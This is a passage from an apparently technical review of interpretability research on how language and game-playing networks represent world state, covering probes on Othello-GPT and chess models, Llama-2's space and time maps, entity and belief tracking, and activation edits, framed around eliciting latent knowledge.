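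Unlike random Othello games, human chess games reflect the players' skill, so a network can predict moves better if it estimates that skill. Karvonen first trained a probe to predict White's Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. This result was hard to interpret because most players' ratings were within a few hundred points of one another. A second probe only had to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was correct 90.5 per cent of the time on the larger network, compared with about 70 per cent on untrained ones.

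The skill estimate was easiest to read from the final layer, and the board from earlier layers. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and some candidate moves while separately estimating skill, and that the skill estimate then influences which move it selects. Editing the network's estimate of either the board or the skill level changed its play. The skill estimate matters for ELK because skill is not stated in the moves and the network was not trained to report it. It also shows a network modelling the people who produced its data, which is one of the ingredients of a human simulator.

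### What a probe score is worth

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang call their random-label test a control task and use it to measure a probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe for parts of speech had a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe did slightly better on the real task, at 97.3 per cent, but it also scored 92.8 per cent on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5. When they cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, it still scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and its selectivity rose to 16.6. Barez and colleagues explain that if selectivity is low, one cannot tell whether the probe has relied on structure relevant to the task.

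Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. In ELMo, an early language model, probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from the first layer than from the second, but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may simply make the word easier to identify, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to control tasks, which give "love" the same label everywhere, although in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. A probe then does best by pure memorisation, which makes the task rather trivial and unlike language. Control tasks are even less suitable for Othello, which has only 60 tokens. A linear probe with 512 numbers to work with could memorise a random label for every token, so its success would reveal little about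 whether it could work out a board.

A different weakness of untrained networks is that they can be too easy to beat. Their random weights mix up the input, so a probe may miss something that is plain in the input itself. In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, a probe on an untrained network scored about 35 per cent, while guessing the most common state of each square at each turn scored 61.8 per cent.

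Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a comparison with the input instead. Let T be the variable of interest, O some simple information taken from the input, and I the whole input. The floor is the share of the variation in T that the best possible predictor could explain from O, and the ceiling is the share it could explain from I:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

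The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor. A probe's score, measured in the same way, then gives the share of the headroom that it recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For variables with a few categories, such as the state of a square, Garg uses accuracy in all three places. In practice, the floor is the best score among a set of standard predictors trained on O.

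The corners of an Othello board offer no headroom, because a disc placed there can never be flipped and so still belongs to whoever placed it. The same is true of the ownership of squares in noughts and crosses. There is also no headroom if the full input does not contain the answer.

For Othello, Garg built floors from three sets of features, each including the one before. The first set contains only the move number and the position of the square, and gives a floor of 0.62. Adding information about the last four moves raises the floor to 0.66. The third set also records whether anyone has played on the square, which player did, and how long ago, which is equivalent to showing the board as if discs never flipped. Its floor is 0.80 when squares are labelled black, white or empty, and 0.81 when they are labelled mine, yours or empty. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the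 board. Anything a probe recovers above the third floor must come from information about which discs have flipped.

| Coding | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −30% |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 45% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 92% |

The linear probe that labels discs as black or white does worse than a predictor that ignores flips, so its score is no evidence that Othello-GPT tracks flips. The probe that labels discs as "mine" or "yours" closes almost all of the gap between that predictor and a perfect score, which is the best evidence from probes alone that the network computes the board state.

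The share of headroom a probe recovers depends heavily on the choice of floor. Against the first set of features, the linear black and white probe would have recovered 33 per cent and looked like a modest success. Garg acknowledges that simple rules of thumb about which discs tend to turn over would raise the third floor and reduce every share in the table. Empty squares contribute a lot to the floor of 0.80, though, and on occupied squares alone the same predictor is right only 64 per cent of the time.

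The nonlinear probe's figure of 45 per cent is probably too low, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions. The original nonlinear probes, trained on more data, reached 98.3 per cent accuracy, which would be about 91 per cent of the headroom above the same floor.

The floor also helps explain a puzzling result about small networks. Hazineh and colleagues found that probes worked well even on a network with a single layer, and in their 8-layer network, probes on the first layer alone reached 90.8 per cent for mine and yours. That is roughly half the possible improvement over a floor of 81 per cent, before the network has had much opportunity to work through a sequence of flips. Some of this improvement may come from rules of thumb, and edits to the activations suggest that the one-layer network doesn't use the board information the probes find.

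A fall in a probe's score can also mislead, because the network may have less information to work with. Garg trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate, which requires inferring how much the studies really differ. When the data became noisier, the probe's R² for a key internal quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling, the highest R² the data allowed, also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The share of headroom recovered was about the same, at 78 per cent before and 82 per cent after. Overseers whose probe does worse in an unfamiliar situation would need to tell whether the network had lost track of the quantity or had less information, but outside such controlled tasks they would rarely know the ceiling.

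### Other architectures, shared structure and broken rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven families of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. After training on the full set of synthetic games, each model's top prediction was an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. More than one architecture can therefore learn the game from moves alone.

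To test whether the models had also learned similar internal representations, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's and measured how well the two then aligned. Average cosine similarity ranged from 69 to 97 per cent across pairs of models, where 100 per cent would mean the activations pointed in the same direction. The method worked about equally well in some runs where it had no matching pairs of positions to learn from.

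It seems doubtful that this is stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes, although Yuan and Søgaard regard it as such. They compared models trained on only 20,000 games. Between 27 and 38 per cent of those models' top predictions on synthetic games were illegal, so what the models shared was not an accurate representation of the board. Models that read the same list of moves might also have similar activations just from recording the moves.

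Another study looks more closely at how Othello-GPT stores the board. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead trained a probe with one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. It converts the activations h into a matrix B(h), and scores the claim that square s is in state c as:

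score(s, c) = rₛᵀ B(h) f_c

This probe reached 99 per cent accuracy with about 57,000 parameters, compared with 98,000 for the ordinary probes. A standard method of compressing the ordinary probes to the same size reached only 85 per cent, so keeping the accuracy high with fewer parameters depends on separating squares from states.

The vectors for the squares also reflect the layout of the board, which the network never saw. About 60 per cent of a square's nearest neighbours among the vectors were also its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors were. For a probe trained on artificial codes of the same boards, the figure was 24 per cent, so the way pieces cluster in real games accounts for only part of the pattern. Lee and colleagues claim only that the network's activations can be decomposed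 into squares and states, not that the network itself keeps the two apart.

*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also tested whether the activations indicate that a move breaks the rules. The study replaced single moves in legal games with three kinds of illegal move: a move to an occupied square, a move to an empty square that traps nothing, and a move that only the other player could legally make. A linear probe on the activations at the altered move distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A second probe, which classified each move as legal or as one of the three violations, was 78 per cent accurate, compared with 25 per cent for guessing.

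The probe did worst on moves to occupied squares, even though these are the easiest violations to detect from the input. The centre squares have no tokens, so every such move repeats an earlier token, and a short program could catch them all without tracking the board. The training games contained no repeated moves, so there was no particular reason for the network to learn to mark them.

Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how much the activations change from each move to the next and looks for a point after which the changes become unusually small. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it ranked the illegal move as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time. This rose to about 75 per cent when they first converted the activations with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of a few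 features from a large learned set. The detector is still too unreliable for practical use. On the raw activations, it flagged 37 per cent of legal moves at the threshold that best balanced missed violations and false alarms.

### Guessing the network's coding

In all the board-reading experiments, the researchers could determine the true board by replaying the moves. This gave them labels for training probes and a way to check each guess about how the network encodes the board. Progress was then quick. Nanda estimates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the core results took about 20 hours of work.

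Without the true board, the first linear probes would have been hard to interpret. Their poor scores were equally compatible with a network that did not represent the board and with one that represented it in another coding. The right coding was simple and made sense for the game, but it was not the one that would seem obvious to a person looking at the board. Lee and colleagues note a similar limitation of their own method, which requires knowing in advance what structure to look for. For a system that models a building or a company, there would be many more plausible codings, and no replay to check them against for the facts that matter most.

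The nonlinear probes recovered the colours before anyone knew that the model encodes pieces as "mine" and "yours", so a sufficiently flexible reporter may not need its designers to guess the coding. But these probes learned from correct labels for every kind of position. A probe flexible enough to compute colour by multiplying ownership by turn can also learn other functions of the moves, including any systematic mistakes in its labels.

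Even with the right coding, to report a disc's colour a direct translator has to combine the network's code for the disc with whose turn it is. For example, the disc on D4 is black before and after Black's first move, so Othello-GPT's reporter should answer "black" both times, but the network's code for that disc changes from "mine" to "yours".

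## Reading places, dates and situations from language models

### A map of the world in Llama-2

Much of the text that language models train on concerns places and dates that anyone can look up, which makes convenient labels for probes. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used such labels to look for a literal map of the world inside Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They assembled six datasets:

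- 39,585 places around the world, such as cities, lakes and buildings
- 29,997 places in the United States
- 19,838 places in New York City
- 37,539 historical figures, with the year each one died
- 31,321 songs, films and books released since 1950
- 28,389 *New York Times* headlines from 2010 to 2020

They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token. For every layer, they fitted a linear regression from these activations to latitude and longitude, or to a date, and tested it on names they had left out.

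In the largest model, linear probes on a layer 60 per cent of the way up had an R² of 0.91 for places worldwide, 0.86 for places in the United States and between 0.75 and 0.89 for the three sets of dates, but only 0.36 for places in New York. Nonlinear probes did little or no better. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher in larger models. Asking for the location in the prompt made little difference, so the model seems to retrieve this information whenever it reads the name.

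Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that language models learn more than a huge collection of superficial statistics. They call their findings basic ingredients of a world model, but acknowledge that a map and a timeline do not predict how anything changes.

They also raise a serious doubt about their own result. The network might represent only which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. A linear probe could then learn to give each direction the latitude and longitude of that country's centre, and the result would look like a map even though the geography came from the probe's labels.

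To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out, then tested them on places in that country. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so guessing would score 0.5. For the largest model, the average error was 0.07 when the probe had been trained on other places in the same country and 0.16 when it had not. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Leaving out a century of historical figures barely changed the error (0.115 against 0.119), while leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.26 to 0.43. They call this weak evidence for a real map, because the network might also have directions for larger or smaller regions that cross borders.

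Their causal tests concern single neurons. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found some that tracked location or date quite well on their own. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they held one such "time neuron" at various values while the model completed statements that a given song, film or book "was written in 19". This changed the decade the model predicted. They also set individual neurons to zero and found the passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one "space neuron", the ten worst-affected passages were all about climate, such as one giving a town's code in a standard climate classification. For another, several were phrases like "one of the oldest cities in", where the next word was "Europe".

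The model evidently uses these neurons, but they aren't necessarily part of a map. A neuron that responds to tropical places would track latitude and help predict climate codes even if the network didn't represent where those places are relative to one another.

### How far word statistics go

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the analysis of world places and historical figures using static word vectors instead of a language model. A static word vector is a list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear near, and it is the same in every context. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, then trained the same kind of linear probe on the same split of the data.

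These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death, depending on which set of word vectors Barenholtz used. Texts about places in the same region share words for languages, institutions and weather, and texts about people from the same era mention the same events. More surprisingly, the vectors for eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those for western places are closer to the names of American universities.

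Llama-2 does much better, at about 0.9 for places, so Barenholtz examined where its advantage comes from. Nearly all the variation in the coordinates is between countries. Predicting each place's position as the average for its true country in the training data gives an R² of about 0.96. Likewise, the deaths span nearly 2,800 years, so knowing only the right century gives an R² of 1.00 after rounding. A high score can therefore come entirely from sorting names into countries and centuries.

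A map should also put places within a country in the right order. To measure this, Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated the remainders. The equivalent test for people used centuries in place of countries.

An averaged word vector also cannot distinguish places or people that share a name. Barenholtz therefore also tried entity vectors, each of which belongs to one Wikipedia article and reflects the words around links to that article. The table compares the results on places and people that have an entity vector. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model trained on less text.

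| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Correlation within countries, latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km | 0.82 |

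For year of death, the results from the entity vectors and Llama-2-7B are statistically indistinguishable, and neither usefully orders people within a single century (correlations of 0.14 and 0.12). For places, the entity vectors match Pythia's R², but their typical error is twice as large.

The low correlations within countries probably understate what Llama-2 represents, because when a probe is fitted to the whole world, its error falls far more from getting countries right than from ordering the places inside them. Barenholtz removed everything in the activations that a place's country could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the remainder. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing the structure shared with averaged word vectors lowered them only to 0.46 and 0.39, so Llama-2 contains some local geography that these word vectors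 lack. For dates, the same procedure left almost nothing (0.03).

In a harder test that held out a whole continent, every representation did worse than a constant guess at the average position of the held-out places. Llama-2-7B, for example, had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When a block of death years was held out, the two language models kept a little accuracy (R² of 0.11 and 0.19), while the static vectors all scored below zero.

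Barenholtz claims that accurate decoding, even for new names, cannot by itself distinguish a map from word associations, not that language models lack internal models of the world. The language models' advantage might reflect either richer word associations or a different kind of structure, and the comparison cannot separate the two. The comparison also favors the entity vectors, because they already identify each place or person and come from Wikipedia, which also supplied the place names. The largest model compared had 7 billion parameters, a tenth of the size of the one that produced Gurnee and Tegmark's best results, and the study doesn't address causal evidence such as the time neuron.

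Spelling provides another baseline, because a place whose name ends in "-shire", for example, is probably in England. Garg computed floors for the three sets of places from runs of two to four letters in their names, and compared these floors with the published probes. The ceiling is unknown here, so Garg set it to 1.

| Places | Floor from spelling (R²) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Share of headroom recovered |
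|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 69–77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63–75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | Little or none |

The New York scores are not evidence of a street-level map, because borough names and numbers in the text could explain them. For the other two sets, the model clearly adds information that spelling doesn't provide.

A model that beats the spelling floor must have learned something about the towns, because nobody could work out where most towns are from their letters. The entity vectors also contain learned knowledge, in the form of associations, so a model that only matches them may still hold facts that a reporter could use. The form of the knowledge matters when the truth differs from the usual associations. Barenholtz recommends testing places whose real location differs from what their names and neighbours suggest. The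 important cases in ELK are like this, because tampering makes a situation differ from what its familiar signs suggest.

### Facts about the world and facts about the situation

A model can store the location of Paris in its parameters during training, because it is the same in every text. The location of a key in a story depends on what has happened so far, so the model has to work it out while reading. A reporter needs this second kind of knowledge far more. People can look up a city's coordinates in an atlas, but in the SmartVault they need to know where a particular diamond is after a particular sequence of actions. Stored facts about diamonds and cameras may help the model infer this, but those facts are the same whether or not a thief has come.

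Word statistics are also less able to explain this kind of evidence. "Ann moved the key from the drawer to the box" and "Ann moved the key from the box to the drawer" contain the same words, so their averaged word vectors are identical and can't show where the key ended up. Other shortcuts could still explain it, such as naming the last place mentioned or assuming that nothing has moved.

The best-known early study is *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021). It used the language models BART and T5 in two simple settings, Alchemy and TextWorld. In Alchemy, a text lists the coloured liquids in some beakers and then gives instructions to pour, mix or drain them. TextWorld generates text adventures with rooms, keys and chests. Li, Nye and Andreas further trained the models to continue such texts, then fitted linear probes that read the state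 of each object from the vectors for the words that mention it.

On Alchemy, the probe on T5 gave the correct final contents for 75.5 per cent of beakers. Assuming that nothing had changed would have been right for 62.7 per cent, so the probe closed about a third of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. It got every beaker right in only 14.3 per cent of texts. On TextWorld, it gave the correct state for 96.9 per cent of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8 per cent for always guessing the most common state. The researchers also took a text in which one beaker had been emptied and replaced T5's vectors for a second beaker with those from a text in which the second beaker was empty. T5's next instruction was then consistent with both beakers being empty 75 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent without the replacement.

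Later work made these results look weaker. Kim and Schuster found in 2023 that most of the probes' accuracy came from trivial cases, according to *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, by Drożdż and Heilbron (2026). Kim and Schuster designed a stricter task, in which a text lists the contents of seven boxes and then describes a series of changes. A question about a box is trivial if none of the changes affected that box, because copying from the opening list gives the right answer, as *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) explains. A dissertation, *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), tested models' predictions in Alchemy instead of probing the models, and reports results contrary to those of Li, Nye and Andreas.

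Current models can answer questions about changing situations. Drożdż and Heilbron wrote short, natural-sounding stories in which people carry objects from place to place, then asked where one object ended up. People chose the right place 79 per cent of the time. Accuracy among the Pythia models rose from 53.5 per cent at 70 million parameters to the human level at 410 million and 89.6 per cent at 12 billion. Two models with about 70 billion parameters were almost always right. Replacing the objects with made-up words made little difference, so the models were not just guessing where such things usually go. Earlier work with the boxes had found this ability only in much larger models with extensive training on code, perhaps because the box texts read more like programs than stories.

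### No running picture of the boxes

A model could answer such questions by keeping an up-to-date record of where everything is, or by searching back through the text once it sees the question. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities on the box task, mainly with CodeLlama-13B. Each text ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box 1 contains the", and they probed the activations at its last word.

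Linear probes for which box each object was in were less than 30 per cent accurate for objects that the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12. Probes for whether each object was in the box named in the question were nearly 90 per cent accurate, where chance was about 50. The activations therefore contained the answer to the question but not the state of all seven boxes. The probes did no better at the full stop before the question. Tang and colleagues also could not decode the updated contents of a box from the sentence that changed them. The model seemed to combine all the changes at once rather than apply them one at a time in successive layers.

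By contrast, probes can read Othello-GPT's whole board at every move, probably because the legal moves always depend on the board, while few words in a text depend on where every object is. Linear probes can also miss information that is encoded in an unexpected way, as they did with black and white discs, so the box results do not prove that a full record is absent.

*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports further evidence against a running record, from interventions on four Gemma and Llama models. In the task, Box R contains a rabbit and Box S contains a sock, and the contents are then swapped. When asked about Box R, the model uses the swap to redirect its search to Box S, then retrieves "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it. If the model had updated its record at the swap, information about the sock should have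 passed through the updated representation of Box R. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 34 per cent for random sets of the same size.

Combining clues at the last moment can cause errors. Tang and colleagues found that when an object leaves a box, CodeLlama marks the word for the object as removed, which makes the model less likely to name the object when asked about any box. This works in the original task because each object exists in only one place. They then wrote texts with a hat in Box 3 and an instruction to remove the hat from Box 0. When asked what Box 3 contained, CodeLlama wrongly left out the hat 84 per cent of the time, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so 49 per cent.

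A probe could also read which object had left which box from the vector for the box number, though less accurately after more operations. Erasing this information did not change the model's answers about removed objects, so the network held a more precise record than the one it used. A reporter that read the mark on the object would pass every test on the original task but fail on the hat. One that read the vector for the box number might get the hat right even though the model got it wrong.

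### What a character believes

For ELK, a model's representation of what people believe matters as well as its representation of what is true. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied stories in which two characters each fill an opaque container. For example, Bob fills one with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Bob believes is in Carla's container, the model should answer "unknown" unless the story mentions that Bob can see what Carla is doing.

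The researchers found that the models answer by a process they call a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside some content that may be needed later. The other copy, the pointer, ends up where the model needs the content, and attention uses the match between the two to fetch it. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, a question about Carla's own container goes as follows:

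1. The model labels each character, container and drink as first or second in order of appearance. In layers 20 to 34, the labels for the characters and containers sit at the words that name them.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the vector for each drink also carries the labels of its character and container.
3. The question supplies pointers for Carla and her container. These match the labels stored with the coffee, and the last token receives the label "second drink".
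4. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses this label to fetch the word "coffee".

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from copying activations between stories. The second story reverses the order of the characters and containers and has different drinks. Its correct answer is "tea", which is also the first drink mentioned. When Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's activations from this story into the original after layer 56, the answer changed from "coffee" to "tea". When they copied them at layers 34 to 52, it changed to "beer", the first drink in the original story. The activations at those layers evidently represented "the first drink", which the model then looked up.

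If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla, the model uses a further lookback to include Carla's actions in its answer about Bob. The model therefore has a way to work out what someone believes from what that person could see, which is almost exactly what a human simulator needs.

Lookbacks also change what a reporter has to do. A city's coordinates are readable as soon as the model has processed its name, but the contents of Carla's container exist at first only as labels attached to words, which the model combines when it is given a question. One could add the question to the text and read the result at the last token, but the model also prepares its reply there, so one might be reading the upcoming reply. A reporter could instead take the labelled words and do the lookups itself. It would then be doing some of the predictor's inference, and an error in its answer might come from the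 reporter rather than the predictor.

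## Editing internal states and tracing the circuits that use them

### Testing whether a network uses what a probe finds

A probe can read a variable that the network never uses, perhaps because the variable is a by-product of another calculation. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation "inert" in a given context if a probe can decode it but it plays no causal role in the response.

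Researchers can test whether a model uses a variable by editing the activations so that the variable takes a new value, copying in activations from a run on another input (patching), or removing the information about it (ablation). Any large enough disturbance changes a network's output, so an edit is convincing only if it produces the output that would be correct if the variable had the new value.

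### Changing a disc in Othello-GPT

Othello suits this test because the rules determine exactly which moves an edited board allows. Suppose Black opens with F4. Black then has discs on D4, E4, F4 and E5, and White has one on D5. White can reply with D3, F3 or F5. If the disc on E5 were white instead, F5 would become illegal, while C3, E3 and G3 would become legal. We can leave the list of moves unchanged, edit only the network's internal record of E5, and see whether its predictions change to match the edited board.

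Li and colleagues ran 2,000 tests of this kind on Othello-GPT, using their nonlinear probe to make the edits:

1. Run the network on part of a game up to a chosen layer, and take the activations x at the latest move.
2. Give x to the probe p and calculate the loss L, which measures how far the probe's reading is from the edited board B′.
3. Keep the probe fixed and adjust the activations by gradient descent until the probe reads the edited board: x′ ← x − α ∂L(p(x), B′)/∂x, where α sets the size of each step.
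4. Put x′ back into the network, run the next layer, and repeat the edit there and in every later layer.

The repetition is necessary because the network tends to undo the edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back because attention was still bringing in unedited information from earlier moves. After more edits in later layers, the network stopped reversing the change. Editing five layers, from the fourth to the eighth, worked best.

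To score a test, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, took the same number of the network's most likely moves, and added up the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each illegal move takes the place of a legal one, so a test with any mistake has at least two errors. The edited network therefore made no mistakes in at least 94 per cent of tests.

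Half of the tests used boards that no legal game can produce. For example, the board with a white disc on E5 is impossible because White always has exactly one disc after Black's first move. On these boards, the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have memorised the right moves for boards that never occur, so its later layers must apply something like the rules to whatever board they receive.

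Nanda and colleagues found a much simpler edit once they knew that the network codes discs as "mine" and "yours". To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

x′ ← x + αd

Here d is the direction and α sets the strength of the edit. To remove a disc, they added the "empty" direction instead. They also tried subtracting the direction that marks a disc as just flipped.

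| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Gradient-based edit | Adding or subtracting a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's owner, second half of the game | 1.99 | – | 0.11 |
| Undo the latest flip of a disc | 1.69 | – | 0.49 |

The edits still work in the second half of the game, where the legal moves can sometimes be read from the model before the board can. Othello-GPT therefore seems to use the board even when it also has a shortcut to the legal moves. *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (Baldwin, 2024) repeats this kind of linear edit and also reports near-perfect results.

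The right effect of making E5 "mine" depends on the other squares. It makes E3 legal if E4 holds an opponent's disc and E3 is empty, and otherwise it may make no difference to E3. The added vector is the same in both cases, so it can't simply make certain moves more likely. The network must combine the edited square with its neighbours, using something like a board.

Li and colleagues also used edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They changed each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the network's preferred move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it was imitating players who consider the whole board.

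### Deleting a chess piece

Karvonen made similar edits to the chess networks. Each test targeted a piece the network was about to move, such as a pawn on C2. Karvonen subtracted the direction for "my pawn on C2" from the activations, left the record of the game unchanged, and sampled five moves. If the edit worked, the moves would be legal on a board without the pawn.

Over 5,000 positions, the edit raised the share of such moves from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent in the larger network and from 41.0 to 90.4 per cent in the smaller one. However, the unedited network often tried to move the missing pawn, so an edit that only made it less likely to move that pawn would also have raised the score.

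The moves that were illegal on the real board are better evidence. The edited larger network made such moves 14.6 per cent of the time, but only 8.0 per cent of its moves were illegal on the board without the piece. At least 6.6 per cent of its moves were therefore legal only if the piece was gone. In these moves the network treated the square as empty, for example by moving a queen to where the pawn had stood.

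When Karvonen deleted the C2 pawn, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct, perhaps because the directions for different pawns overlap. Too strong an edit makes the network produce illegal moves and random characters. A failed edit is therefore hard to interpret, since the network may not use the variable, or the edit may have damaged something else the network needs.

Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of the players' skill by adding the difference between its average activations in 2,000 games by strong players and in 2,000 by weak ones. In ordinary games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, this raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6 to 72.3 per cent, while subtracting the difference cut it to 11.9 per cent. In games that began with 20 random moves, adding the difference raised the win rate from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent, so the network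 could play better than its unedited output suggested. A likely explanation is that the random moves resembled weak play, and the network, whose task was to predict the players' moves, therefore predicted more weak ones.

### One network, several sets of rules

A language model reads many kinds of text that follow different rules, and it might keep a separate world model for each. *MetaOthello* tests this on a small scale by training 8-layer networks on equal mixtures of two games, such as Othello and one of these variants:

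- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a trapped line. The game departs from Othello once a move traps three or more discs in a line.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. The starting position is different, and players can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
- Iago has the same rules as Othello, but it scrambles the tokens, so the token for one square stands for another.

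The researchers trained separate probes for each game and compared the probes' directions. The average cosine similarity was about 0.95 in most layers for Othello and NoMidFlip, but only about 0.67 for Othello and DelFlank. The researchers then edited the network's internal board state in one game using the directions from the other game's probe. These edits worked nearly as well as edits with the matching probe, even between Othello and DelFlank. The network seems to use one representation of the board for both games.

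The probe directions for Othello and Iago, the scrambled game, were unrelated at first, with a similarity of 0.03. A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled directions. When the researchers gave the network an ordinary Othello game and applied a single rotation to its activations at one layer, it predicted the right moves for Iago almost perfectly. This worked at every layer except the last. The representation of the board therefore has the same structure whichever tokens stand for the squares.

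A shared representation creates a difficulty because the same list of moves can lead to one board in Othello and another in NoMidFlip. The network handles this with a small circuit, in which the MLP in layer 4 adds a signal on the squares where the two boards differ and one attention head in layer 5 passes it on. The researchers tested the circuit on openings that are legal in both games, measuring the probability that the network gave to next moves legal in only one. Moves legal only in Othello received 48 per cent of that probability. Pushing the circuit towards Othello raised this share to 68 per cent, and pushing it towards NoMidFlip cut it to 1 per cent. The same intervention on another head in layer 5 had no effect.

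In a related test, the researchers pushed only the layer-5 activations towards NoMidFlip. The network's moves then followed the NoMidFlip rules more closely, but probes recovered the NoMidFlip board hardly any better than before. A reporter that described only the board would have missed the change in the rules the network was applying.

DelFlank produced a different result. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Othello after ten moves. The network treats these rare games as Othello. At layer 5, a probe could still read the Othello board with about 99 per cent accuracy, but the DelFlank board with only 67 per cent. Pushing layer 2 towards DelFlank raised accuracy on the DelFlank board to 77 per cent. A network may thus drop an interpretation that was very unlikely in training. If a predictor's training data contained almost no tampering, it might likewise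 drop the possibility that someone has hacked the camera, and a reporter couldn't then read that possibility from the predictor. However, these results come from small networks that learned two games at a time, and a large model has far more capacity to keep alternative interpretations.

### Maps that models build but do not use

Othello-GPT learned a single game from millions of examples. A general-purpose model often has to work out an unfamiliar situation from one prompt, and two studies from 2026 suggest that it may represent the situation internally without using that representation.

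Both studies use prompts that describe a map indirectly. In a typical case, 16 unrelated words occupy the squares of a 4 × 4 grid, and the prompt lists the words along a random walk through the grid. Consecutive words are always neighbours, so a long enough walk reveals the grid. Park and colleagues had found in 2025 that a model's activations for the words gradually come to reflect their layout.

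Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. One of their measures is the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring words have similar activations:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation vector for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The researchers divide E by the same sum over all pairs of words, so just shrinking the activations doesn't lower the score.

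They first asked the models to continue the walk, counting any neighbour of the last word as correct. The models did this reliably when the walk was part of their own unfinished reply, but struggled when it was in the user's message, separated from the reply by a few formatting tokens. The map was about equally clear in both cases, and if anything slightly clearer in the second.

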